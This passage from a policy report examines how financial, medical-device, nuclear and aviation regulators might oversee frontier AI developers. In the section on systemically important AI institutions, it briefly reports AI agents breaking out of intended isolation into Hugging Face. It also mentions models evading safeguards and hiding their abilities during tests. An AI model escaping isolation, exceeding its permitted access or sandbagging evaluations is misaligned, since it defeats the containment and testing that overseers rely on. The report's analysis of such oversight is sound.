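The EU's regime is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also sets resilience duties for European banks. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designated nineteen providers in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025*.

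| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, added in 2023 | DORA, Article 31 |
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually after a regulator recommends it | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| Criteria | Disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it | Effect of a large failure on financial services; importance of the firms that rely on the supplier; use in critical functions; difficulty of replacing it |
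| Who oversees | The Bank of England, PRA and FCA jointly | One of the three authorities, as lead overseer |
| Main powers | Demand information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules, give directions; as a last resort, stop the supplier from serving financial firms | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations; daily penalties for obstruction |
| Designated | Four companies | Nineteen companies |

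The British authorities have stronger powers than those in the EU because they can write binding rules for a designated supplier. A supplier in the EU may reject a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service, which would also hurt the banks.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the nineteen companies on the EU's first list or the four on Britain's. Some of the designated companies belong to groups that develop frontier models. Both regimes designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, for example, but not Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. Banks can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the big cloud companies. If a bank depends on such a service, the regulators may be able to ask the cloud company how it would cope if the model became unavailable, but they could not question the developer with the same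 authority.

FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) notes that the Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers. The case for starting with cloud providers was good, because a widely used supplier isn't necessarily a critical one. In April the Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using generative AI in ways that threatened the financial system. A day's outage at OpenAI that month would have left many bank employees to write summaries without AI, while a day's outage of Amazon's cloud could have stopped payments.

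This will change as banks let models make payments or decide on loans. Designation takes around six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, so the Treasury would need to begin before banks' dependence on these models became dangerous.

### Continuity of service and the safety of a release

If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the regulators could ask how long its service might be down, whether it has working backups, how it tests updates and how quickly it would tell banks about an incident. The answers would help every bank that uses the company's models. But designation would not give the regulators power to decide whether OpenAI should release its next model to the public.

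The purpose of the law limits regulators' reach. They oversee a critical third party because an interruption of its service could hurt the financial system. The British government said this oversight covers only "the systemic services provided to the financial sector" and not a company's wider operations. But a new model could help criminals attack banks even while the developer's service to those banks runs normally, because the attacker may be a different customer or someone who stole the model.

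Mythos would have been an odd candidate for designation. Very few organisations had access to it in the spring of 2026, so its sudden withdrawal would have disrupted almost none of the financial system. It alarmed supervisors because of the harm people could do by misusing it, which the designation criteria do not measure.

Continuity and safety can conflict. If a developer finds that a model on sale can evade its safeguards, the safest response may be to switch it off immediately. A regulator responsible for continuity would want months of notice, because a bank may have built its fraud checks on that model. Regulators could reconcile the two aims by requiring banks to have a fallback. But a developer overseen only by a financial regulator would get much more direction on keeping its models available than on when to withdraw them.

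Designation would bring some safety benefits. A supplier with good security is less likely to lose a model to thieves, and a regulator with a right to information might hear about a dangerous flaw earlier. In July the European authorities said they were already talking to designated suppliers about how those companies were adapting to frontier AI (ESMA, *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks*). Their stated purpose was to manage risks and keep services to finance running.

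### Bailey's letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), asked governments to reach AI developers because financial authorities could not do so themselves. He made the request in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026. The FSB published the letter on 31 August, as the ministers and governors gathered in Asheville, North Carolina.

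Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern for financial stability. Much of what he wanted from financial firms was already familiar, such as faster repairs and stronger recovery, but he also wanted them to prepare for more severe attacks. He said they should plan for disruption at many firms at once, or in technology that the firms share, and be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. He also warned that differences between countries' laws and defences could become a weakness, because an incident in one country can spread through shared suppliers.

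He also wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced frontier models, which increases risks "for the financial sector and beyond" (Hindustan Times, *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*). He called on jurisdictions to make supporting safe and responsible release and deployment a priority (FSB, 2026).

This was the closest any public call by a financial authority came to the summit agenda in 2026. Bailey used the Bletchley term for the models, was concerned with what happens at developers before release, and looked to governments, as the summits had. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* described the letter as an attempt to push safety controls "further upstream", from banks to developers. In this report's terms for uptake, Bailey adopted part of the agenda, whereas most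 bank supervisors had only adapted it.

The call was also much vaguer than what ministers had promised in Seoul two years earlier. The FSB's announcement includes no thresholds, tests or deadline. A government could claim to support safe release whether it passed a licensing law or only praised a company's voluntary policy. Bailey did not ask for the FSB or its members to have powers over developers, so he stopped short of the fullest version of the fourth step of uptake, in which a regulator demands something from developers or seeks the power to do so.

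The finance ministers who received the letter were also only partly the right audience. They control budgets and have influence in cabinet, but other ministries are usually responsible for AI law. The letter gave them a reason to raise the matter with colleagues, and it came from a central banker they already listened to. That may have more effect than another communiqué from a summit they did not attend.

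The FSB said it would look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", which in practice meant work on financial firms. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that the board was examining how these firms could safely use frontier models for defence, and how they could better respond to and recover from severe disruption.

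Six weeks later, Bailey wrote to the same officials again, before their October meeting in Bangkok. According to the FSB's announcement, which Basar (2026) carried in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, he noted the risks of AI and called for continued vigilance. In the announcement, the board introduces its finished practices for financial firms and promises more work next year on the safe adoption of AI across the financial system, but does not repeat the call for safe model release. In the meantime, six American companies had signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, probably more because of the summer's hacking incidents than because of Bailey.

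### The European Systemic Risk Board's options

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had examined the same problem in more detail eight weeks before Bailey's letter. It monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole and can issue warnings and recommendations, but not binding orders. In June it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". On 7 July it published a formal warning and an analytical note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

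The ESRB argues mainly that frontier models leave banks less time to test software repairs before an attack. Someone who finds a serious software flaw usually gives the maker up to 90 days to repair it before making the flaw public. After that, attackers used to need days or weeks to build a working attack, and banks tested their repairs in the meantime. The ESRB thinks frontier models can cut that time to hours. It concluded that there was no fully effective framework for reducing this risk and that banks could not solve the problem individually.

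The note refers to policy options without listing them. The table sorts the requests and suggestions in the note and in the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026). It also includes the board's call for more EU capacity, expertise and autonomy, from its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

| For financial firms and their supervisors | For developers and governments |
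|---|---|
| Operators of payment, settlement and other market systems should review and update their cyber defences | The EU should arrange timely and proportionate access to new frontier models for the Union and its member states |
| Boards should take responsibility, plan responses and pay for them | The EU should build up its own capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy |
| Firms need to know where they use AI, including in suppliers' products | The Commission could use its interpretation and enforcement of the AI Act to deal with some of the risks |
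| Firms could extend existing joint initiatives to share frontier models for defence | AI companies, software makers, security firms and open-source maintainers should take part in a coordinated response |
| Supervisors should reflect the risk in their tests, expectations and scenarios | |

Supervisors can check whether firms act on the requests made to them. The European Central Bank, for example, gave large euro area banks until 31 October to produce action plans. The requests in the right-hand column have no deadline, and the ESRB cannot set one for the Commission or for a company in California.

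The ESRB's clearest request about developers' models is for wider access to them. It did not ask anyone to delay a release or set a threshold for one. It worried that European banks would be defending themselves without the tools that American banks already had. All three of its hypothetical scenarios include this disadvantage. In one, foreign intelligence services gain lasting footholds in most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months, while the EU fails to obtain models that might have helped find them. In another, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems, then leaks its model to criminals to add to the damage.

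The worry was reasonable, because Anthropic had cut off foreign users in June under an American export control order, which Washington lifted only six days before the ESRB published its note. The ESRB also pointed out that only one prominent developer, the French company Mistral, has its headquarters in the EU. But wider access conflicts with caution, because every additional organisation with a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal it. The ESRB expected attackers to obtain such models eventually, through leaks or theft among other routes. Giving vetted defenders access before a public release would serve both aims, because banks could repair their systems while attackers still lacked the model. This would require someone with the authority to make the developer delay the public release.

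The AI Act is the only item in the right-hand column with legal force, through the duties it places on model providers wherever they are headquartered. The ESRB sensibly went no further than treating it as a possible avenue, because the Commission enforces those duties and a board of central bankers and supervisors has no authority to tell it how to do so.

### Treating developers like systemically important banks

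After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that supervising banks one at a time had missed risks that built up across all of them. They began to identify global systemically important banks, whose failure could bring down others. These banks must hold more capital than their competitors, disclose more and prepare plans for an orderly closure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a list of them every year, which raises the question of whether there should be a similar list for frontier AI developers.

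Pranav Mehta, a researcher with the AI safety programme MATS, develops a version of the idea in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). He proposes a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have wide consequences because of their models' capabilities, their computing power or the number of systems that depend on them. He starts with the models that laboratories use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated. A government clearing house would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches, then pass them to groups of experts with plans prepared in advance.

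Banks hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. Mehta's laboratories would instead face stricter controls in proportion to the riskiness of their models, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower deployment and independent audits. He uses three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely connected model in the industry. A model with a C of 100, an A of 0.9 and an R of 0.5 scores 45. If the laboratory isolates the model and R falls to 0.01, the score falls to 0.9.

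The second measure counts hours of expert testing, giving more weight to testers who are independent or have deeper access. A thousand hours by a fully independent tester who could only send the model ordinary requests would count as 200, because Mehta provisionally gives that kind of access a weight of 0.2. Three hundred hours by the same tester with full access to the model's internals would count as 300. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to trick it or when it works on long tasks.

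The formula can understate the damage a model could do if it escaped isolation. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face, so their reach would have looked very small just before the attack. Mehta anticipated this problem and would set a minimum value of R for highly capable models. The right minimum is hard to choose, though, because it depends on how likely a model is to escape, which the laboratory doesn't know.

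Mehta's proposal handles risks that several laboratories share better. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work against similar models at other companies before they notice. A clearing house that received reports from all of them could send out a warning the same day. Mehta would also tighten controls across the industry when capabilities are advancing unusually fast, as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a credit boom.

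The comparison with banks is weakest on how harm occurs. A systemically important bank endangers others when it fails, but a frontier developer can do so while it is thriving, by selling a model that works extremely well. Capital absorbs a bank's losses after something has gone wrong, whereas extra hours of testing can't absorb the harm a model causes after release. Plans for orderly closure would matter mostly to customers who depend on the service, and critical third party regimes already address that concern.

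Financial authorities also lack the mandate to run such a regime. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate non-bank companies as systemically important only if they are predominantly financial, which OpenAI is not. Mehta suggests giving the job instead to the Commerce Department's export control bureau and its AI testing centre in the United States, and to bodies such as the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute elsewhere. He acknowledges that neither American body can currently compel companies to report incidents, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. This would have much the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, since a laboratory could leave when the controls became expensive.

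Legislators could change the mandate, but that would not give supervisors the expertise they need. Bank supervisors know how to examine a large, secretive company from the inside over many years, a skill that is scarcer in AI policy than in finance. But they have not learned to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. A central bank that had to learn this would compete with the safety institutes for the same few specialists, and would probably lose many of them to the AI laboratories.

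The strongest reason for financial authorities not to take the lead is duplication. The regulators of hospitals, power stations and airlines would have as good a claim to oversee the AI developers their sectors depend on, and a developer could end up with a dozen overseers, each wanting a different test. In the EU, the Commission already supervises models with systemic risk. A second designation by financial authorities would add paperwork, and each authority might assume that the other was checking for the most serious dangers.

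This objection is much weaker in Britain and the United States, where no authority has comparable legal powers over frontier developers. Still, it would be a mistake to give bank supervisors those powers merely because the supervisors already exist. It would be better to give an AI authority power over releases and financial authorities a right to be heard. For example, before a developer released a model with unusual cyber abilities, the AI authority could warn the Bank of England, and the Bank could explain how many weeks the payment systems needed for repairs. The AI authority would then decide whether to delay the release.

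## Medical device regulators and general-purpose models

Unlike bank supervisors, medical device regulators can keep many products off the market until the maker shows that they are safe. But this power covers software only if it has a medical purpose. Device law therefore covers a simple program whose maker says it detects skin cancer, but it might not cover a frontier model that regularly answers questions about symptoms.

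### The purpose a maker declares

In British law, a device's intended purpose is generally the use that the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. If that use includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, the product is a medical device. Eight months before the Bletchley summit, the MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices in Britain, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a model with only general purposes and no medical claims was unlikely to be a device. A model probably is a device if its developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims that people can use it for them.

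A manufacturer's claims can determine whether software is a medical device, even when its function stays the same. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) is guidance on ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. It gives the example of two scribes that both summarise the conversation for the doctor to check. Only the one with medical claims is a device, because its manufacturer says that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

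A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product from regulation if the manufacturer's website or sales presentations imply the opposite. An AI scribe with an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, even if it displays such a disclaimer.

Under American law, whether a product is a medical device depends on its "intended use", which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer from the design as well as from the maker's statements. References to disease, or functions that suggest clinical decision-making, can bring even lower-risk software under the agency's oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The EU's definition is close to the British one, since Britain's device rules still derive from EU directives.

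### One model sold as three products

A company might sell the same frontier model as a general assistant, a note-taking tool for doctors, and a tool that diagnoses illness from patients' records.

| Product | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant without medical claims | Outside device law | Outside device law | Outside device law, though the AI Act puts duties on the model's provider |
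| Note-taker whose summaries a doctor checks | Usually outside device law | Outside device law | Usually outside if it only records; less certain if it interprets what it hears |
| Diagnostic tool | Usually a device; the maker must show the FDA that it is safe and effective, or equivalent to a device already on sale | A device; the maker declares that it meets the rules, and an independent body must certify it in Class IIa or above | A device, normally in Class IIa or above; the maker needs clinical evidence and a certificate from an independent body |

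No one has to prove to a device regulator that a general-purpose assistant gives good medical advice. Hospitals largely have to judge AI note-takers for themselves. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England tells health service organisations to pay close attention to what their chosen product can do and to check that it has device certification if required.

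The manufacturer of the diagnostic tool has to supply the evidence. If a firm builds the tool on a model it rents from a developer and sells the tool under its own name, that firm is the manufacturer. It must show how the finished product performs, although it may know very little about how the developer trained the model. Device law doesn't require the developer to help, so the firm depends on its contract with the developer, much as a bank does.

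Britain and the United States scrutinise some diagnostic tools less than others. In Britain, diagnostic software can stay in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products, if it doesn't allow "direct diagnosis". This means roughly that the software neither makes the diagnosis nor provides the decisive information for it. In the United States, Congress in 2016 excluded some software that supports health professionals from medical device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. The exclusion doesn't apply if the same tool is sold to patients.

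### Approval needs a claim to test

The Seoul ministers' "proactive measures" would have been familiar to device regulators, because American law has required approval before sale for the riskiest devices since 1976. The summits' focus on general-purpose models fits device law much less well, because approval depends on a claim that a regulator can test. For a skin cancer detector, the regulator can check how many cancers it finds and how many harmless moles it flags. An assistant that drafts speeches and also explains rashes has no such measure, because its maker has promised no particular level of medical accuracy.

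As with bank lending, tests for dangerous capabilities wouldn't provide that measure. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the related point that asking whether a model is safe is not enough, because safety also depends on where the model is used, who uses it and for what purpose. Device law has use-based assessment built into it.

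### American advice on generative AI, then looser rules

On 20 and 21 November 2024, the FDA held the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, and asked it about devices that use generative AI. The topics were evaluation before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale (FDA, *Summary Minutes for Day 1*, 2024), and the second day concentrated on monitoring (FDA, *Summary Minutes for Day 2*, 2024). Members and other participants sometimes disagreed (Craven, *Generative AI*, 2024). The consumer group Public Citizen wanted stricter requirements, and Jones Day concluded in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) that the agency might need additional controls.

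The committee's agenda concerned generative AI, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) defines as models that mimic the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content. This definition covers small models as well as frontier ones. It is almost identical to the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, so the order is a more likely source than any summit. The agenda's three topics did not include misuse by attackers or loss of control.

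In early December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on planned changes to AI devices. A manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts this plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. This suits a company that retrains its own skin cancer detector every year. The plan is much harder to use for a device built on another company's frontier model, because that company decides when to replace the model and may not say what has changed. The guidance covers AI devices generally and does not treat frontier models separately.

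The FDA then relaxed its policy on software near the boundary of what counts as a medical device. In July 2025 it had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA held that measuring blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing disease. On 6 January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on general wellness products so that some wearables can report such measurements without counting as devices, provided the wearables are for wellness only. It revised its guidance on decision-support software the same day.

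FDA commissioner Martin Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Yet neither document specifically mentions artificial intelligence, let alone frontier models, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They also found it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

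Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* described the documents as relaxing limits on wearables and AI chatbots, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* said they were not wholesale revisions. Both readings are defensible, because the FDA gave makers more leeway but kept intended use as the test. Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) reports that Makary also said the agency was developing a new framework for AI.

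### The AI Airlock

The MHRA told ministers in 2024 that it would apply its existing device regulations to AI. It works with manufacturers in a sandbox called the AI Airlock to test how well those regulations suit the technology. The pilot, which ended in March 2025, attracted 40 applications. The agency accepted five products, and four completed the programme.

The Airlock uses three kinds of test. In simulation workshops, experts discuss how the rules would apply to a product. Virtual tests examine the AI on a computer. In real-world tests, the AI runs alongside doctors on anonymised patient data, but nobody uses its output to make decisions about patients.

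One pilot product, SmartGuideline, answers medical questions using passages retrieved from national clinical guidelines. In a virtual test with 436 questions, it produced no hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), while a baseline model without retrieval produced 23, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). That is a good result, but prepared questions can't show how well the tool would answer those doctors ask on a busy ward. Another project monitored the use of AI on 180 reports at two hospitals. At one, clinicians relied on the AI too much, partly because they were tired and short of time.

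The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, and three of the seven used large language models. One was TORTUS, an ambient scribe whose maker had registered it as a Class I device. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found some evidence of possible out-of-scope content in about 39 percent of the real-world notes TORTUS produced without active guardrails, and in 20 percent with guardrails. Out-of-scope content is output that goes beyond documentation, such as a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the consultation.

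The percentages come from the manufacturer's own case study and don't measure how often the extra content was wrong or potentially harmful. Still, they show a serious weakness in using declared purpose to decide what counts as a device. Under the July 2026 guidance, unintended output does not by itself give a product a new intended purpose. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, but a scribe intended only to summarise is outside its remit. A scribe could therefore exceed its stated purpose in one note out of five and still not be a device.

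TORTUS also showed why tests before sale are not enough. A guardrail against attempts to trick the model worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to trick it. A second safeguard, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both settings. Participants worried that doctors would check notes less carefully as they came to trust the tool, making the remaining errors harder to catch.

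The health company Numan asked whether Nu, an AI coach it treats as a wellness tool, would become a medical device if it explained users' blood test results. Workshop participants thought it might, once it interpreted an individual's medical data. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* gives a simpler example of how context matters. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but participants thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. Features that seem harmless separately, such as a memory of past symptoms and personalised advice, can also together resemble medical monitoring.

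NHS England tested a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital, as Templeman-Coleman (2026) describes in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. The plan for future changes to the tool covered new prompts and a new underlying model. A change could not go ahead if it failed agreed checks, for example on hallucinations or completeness. The British government has since drafted regulations that would recognise such plans, but only for products that need independent certification, which would exclude most Class I devices because their makers certify them themselves.

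Neither the executive summary of the pilot report nor the findings of the second phase mention frontier AI, the summits or the AI Security Institute. The guidance on scribes comes closer, since it says that many of these tools rely on "powerful, general purpose Large Language Models". In this report's terms, the MHRA has taken the first step of uptake, though it uses a different term for the models, and has begun the second by examining how they depart from their intended purpose.

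### Doctors object, and a commission proposes learner plates

The guidance on scribes upset many doctors. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* called it a departure from earlier NHS policy, under which suppliers needed a Class I registration to join an approved list. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* said it left doctors to judge the accuracy of products they were not trained to assess. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, defended the guidance as a way to remove ambiguity and speed up the use of lower-risk tools, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*.

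The registration that doctors wanted to keep gave fairly weak protection, because nobody checks a Class I manufacturer's statement of purpose before sale. But Class I manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, and device law puts no such duty on makers of products that aren't devices. Losing that duty matters for scribes, because the Airlock found problems during use that tests had missed. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, 2026).

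The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body that the MHRA set up, published its recommendations on 10 September. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73 percent of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls often want change, so the figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

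The commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers, a clearer definition of a medical device and a review of products that manufacturers place in Class I themselves, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports.

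Staged authorisation resembles the summits' idea of testing a model before wide release, but the learner stage would begin in hospitals, possibly long after the developer had released the underlying model to everyone else. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), which announced the recommendations, does not mention frontier AI, the summits or a safety institute. The government had not yet responded when the commission reported.

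### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) dealt with general-purpose models more directly in January 2024, when it published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images or other data and produce several kinds of output. WHO uses this term, rather than the summits' word "frontier", for the technology behind products such as ChatGPT. The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health care providers.

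WHO recommended that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models and applications intended for health care. It also recommended independent audits after release for such models used on a large scale. These measures would reach further towards developers than British or American device law does, but they would still depend on intended use, as that law does. WHO guidance doesn't bind governments or developers, so national regulators still need the legal powers to carry it out.

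### Biological misuse belongs to other authorities

Device regulators have little to do with preventing the biological misuse that worried governments at Bletchley and Seoul, even though the harm would be medical. A model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus has no declared medical purpose, so it is not a medical device. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models for this danger. In the EU, the Commission can enforce the duties of providers whose models pose systemic risks. The FDA's main role would be to review vaccines and treatments after an attack.

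### Whether health chatbots need a regulator

Many people ask general assistants for medical help, regardless of the products' stated purpose. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), by PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, reports that patients often use public AI tools for mental health support. These tools typically lack clinical validation. The developer of a general assistant can avoid device law by making no medical claims, while a small company that openly sells a mental health chatbot has to pay for clinical evidence.

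This also puts careful manufacturers at a disadvantage. Participants in the Airlock workshop feared that if a regulated product refused to answer questions outside its approved purpose, users would turn to a general model that answered everything. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, though the MHRA did not adopt this as policy. Some of the participants make competing products. A complete ban would hurt people who can't easily see a doctor, and it would be hard to enforce because there is no clear line between explaining what anaemia is and telling a tired person that they may have it.

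The argument that general-purpose models fall outside device regulators' mandate is stronger than it may look. If every program that can answer a medical question counted as a medical device, regulators would have to oversee search engines too. They might also have to review each update to an assistant that people mostly use for other things, and they lack the staff for that. A developer could also challenge them in court for exceeding their statutory powers. British guidance says that software which only reproduces medical texts isn't a device, even when doctors use it to reach a diagnosis.

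But regulators could do more about products that fall between a general assistant and a diagnostic tool. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records. The company says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. A product that explains a person's own test results raises the same question as Numan's coach. The MHRA already considers implied claims and what a reasonable user would expect from a product's design and presentation, so it could examine such a feature under existing law without claiming authority over the whole assistant.

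Legislators should decide how to regulate a general-purpose assistant that makes no medical claims. They could require its developer to test how it answers common health questions and to report serious harm, without making the FDA or the MHRA approve every version. The commission's call for a clearer definition of a medical device is a good opportunity for the British government to decide who should receive those reports.

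## Nuclear, aviation and energy regulators

Like device regulators, nuclear and aviation regulators can keep a system out of use until someone has shown that it is safe, but they usually demand stronger evidence than device regulators do. Energy regulators rely more on licences and technical standards, although the engineers who build control systems for power networks use many of the same methods. All three sectors use much of the same software as banks, so the models that alarmed bank supervisors in April 2026 threatened them too.

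### Safety cases and certification

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. At a nuclear plant, the operator writes it and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Suppose an operator wants a new system that shuts down the reactor when the coolant gets too hot. The operator lists what could go wrong, works out how much harm each failure could do, and states how reliable the system must be, perhaps failing no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. It then has to show that the system meets that target, using design documents, test results and the record of similar equipment.

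Aviation relies on certification, in which an authority checks a design against published requirements before the aircraft type can carry passengers. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once per billion flight hours. For critical software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, then test all of it.

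They need this detail because tests alone cannot support such claims. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls below 5 percent when n reaches about 3/p. The nuclear operator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. To show the same confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours, an aircraft maker would need about three billion hours of flight without a failure, which would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft more than 34 years of flying continuously.

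### Why a large language model is hard to certify

Engineers can specify exactly when a shutdown system should act, but nobody can write down the right answer to every question a control room operator might type into a language model. A language model also has no separate piece of code for each requirement. It runs the same arithmetic whether its answer is right or wrong, so testing all the code proves almost nothing about the billions of numbers set in training.

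The calculation above also assumes that the tests resemble real demands. Engineers can test a temperature sensor across its whole known range, but language has no such range, and two questions with the same meaning can get different answers. If the developer replaces the model, the count of successful tests goes back to zero.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress required in 2018, that existing software practices do not cover what machine learning systems learn from data. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

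A small neural network that detects cracks in photographs of welds is much easier to assess than a general model, because it has one task and a known set of images. A language model that drafts an inspector's notes may need no certification if someone checks the notes. Assessment is hardest when a general model would perform a task that safety depends on.

### A grid for nuclear AI

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) said this was the first time international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the sector. The work began before the summits, in March 2022, and a working group followed that November, according to a briefing for the World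 Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS (2024)).

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the AI operates.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human control |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: the most flexibility | Region 2: less time for people to step in, so the model needs careful upkeep |
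| Failure could have a significant effect | Region 3: for example, help with designing safety systems; people must check the output thoroughly | Region 4: for example, AI that optimises reactor control; people may not be able to check in time |

This is also use-based assessment, with two of the factors that American bank examiners now consider. The regulators warn that a use can look safer than it is. In their example, an AI system with no connection to the reactor analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which makes the reactor less safe because it shuts down more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems.

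The regulators say that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also consider testing alone unable to provide significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. They therefore recommend surrounding the AI with the simplest possible technology. For instance, a model might suggest how far to open a valve while a conventional limiter blocks any setting outside a safe range. The safety case would rest on the limiter, which engineers know how to assess, and would not require them to understand how the model works.

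This works well where engineers can define the safe range in advance. It is much less helpful for written advice, since each sentence in a bad maintenance plan may look sensible. The regulators accept that in some uses failure would be so severe that an operator would find AI very hard to justify. In others, a modest risk may be worth taking. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might damage the box, but it would spare workers a dose of radiation.

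Regulators are also worried about the people who would supervise the AI. Reactor operators learn to trust their instruments because the instruments are predictable. They might refuse to trust an AI adviser, or trust it so completely that they stop checking its advice.

The regulators list language models among the available technologies but warn that large, monolithic models may be hard to question or diagnose. They stress that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one country's approval of a system would not bind the other two. They do not mention frontier AI or the summits, and a footnote excludes the danger of AI-assisted cyber intrusion from the paper's scope.

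### What followed the nuclear paper

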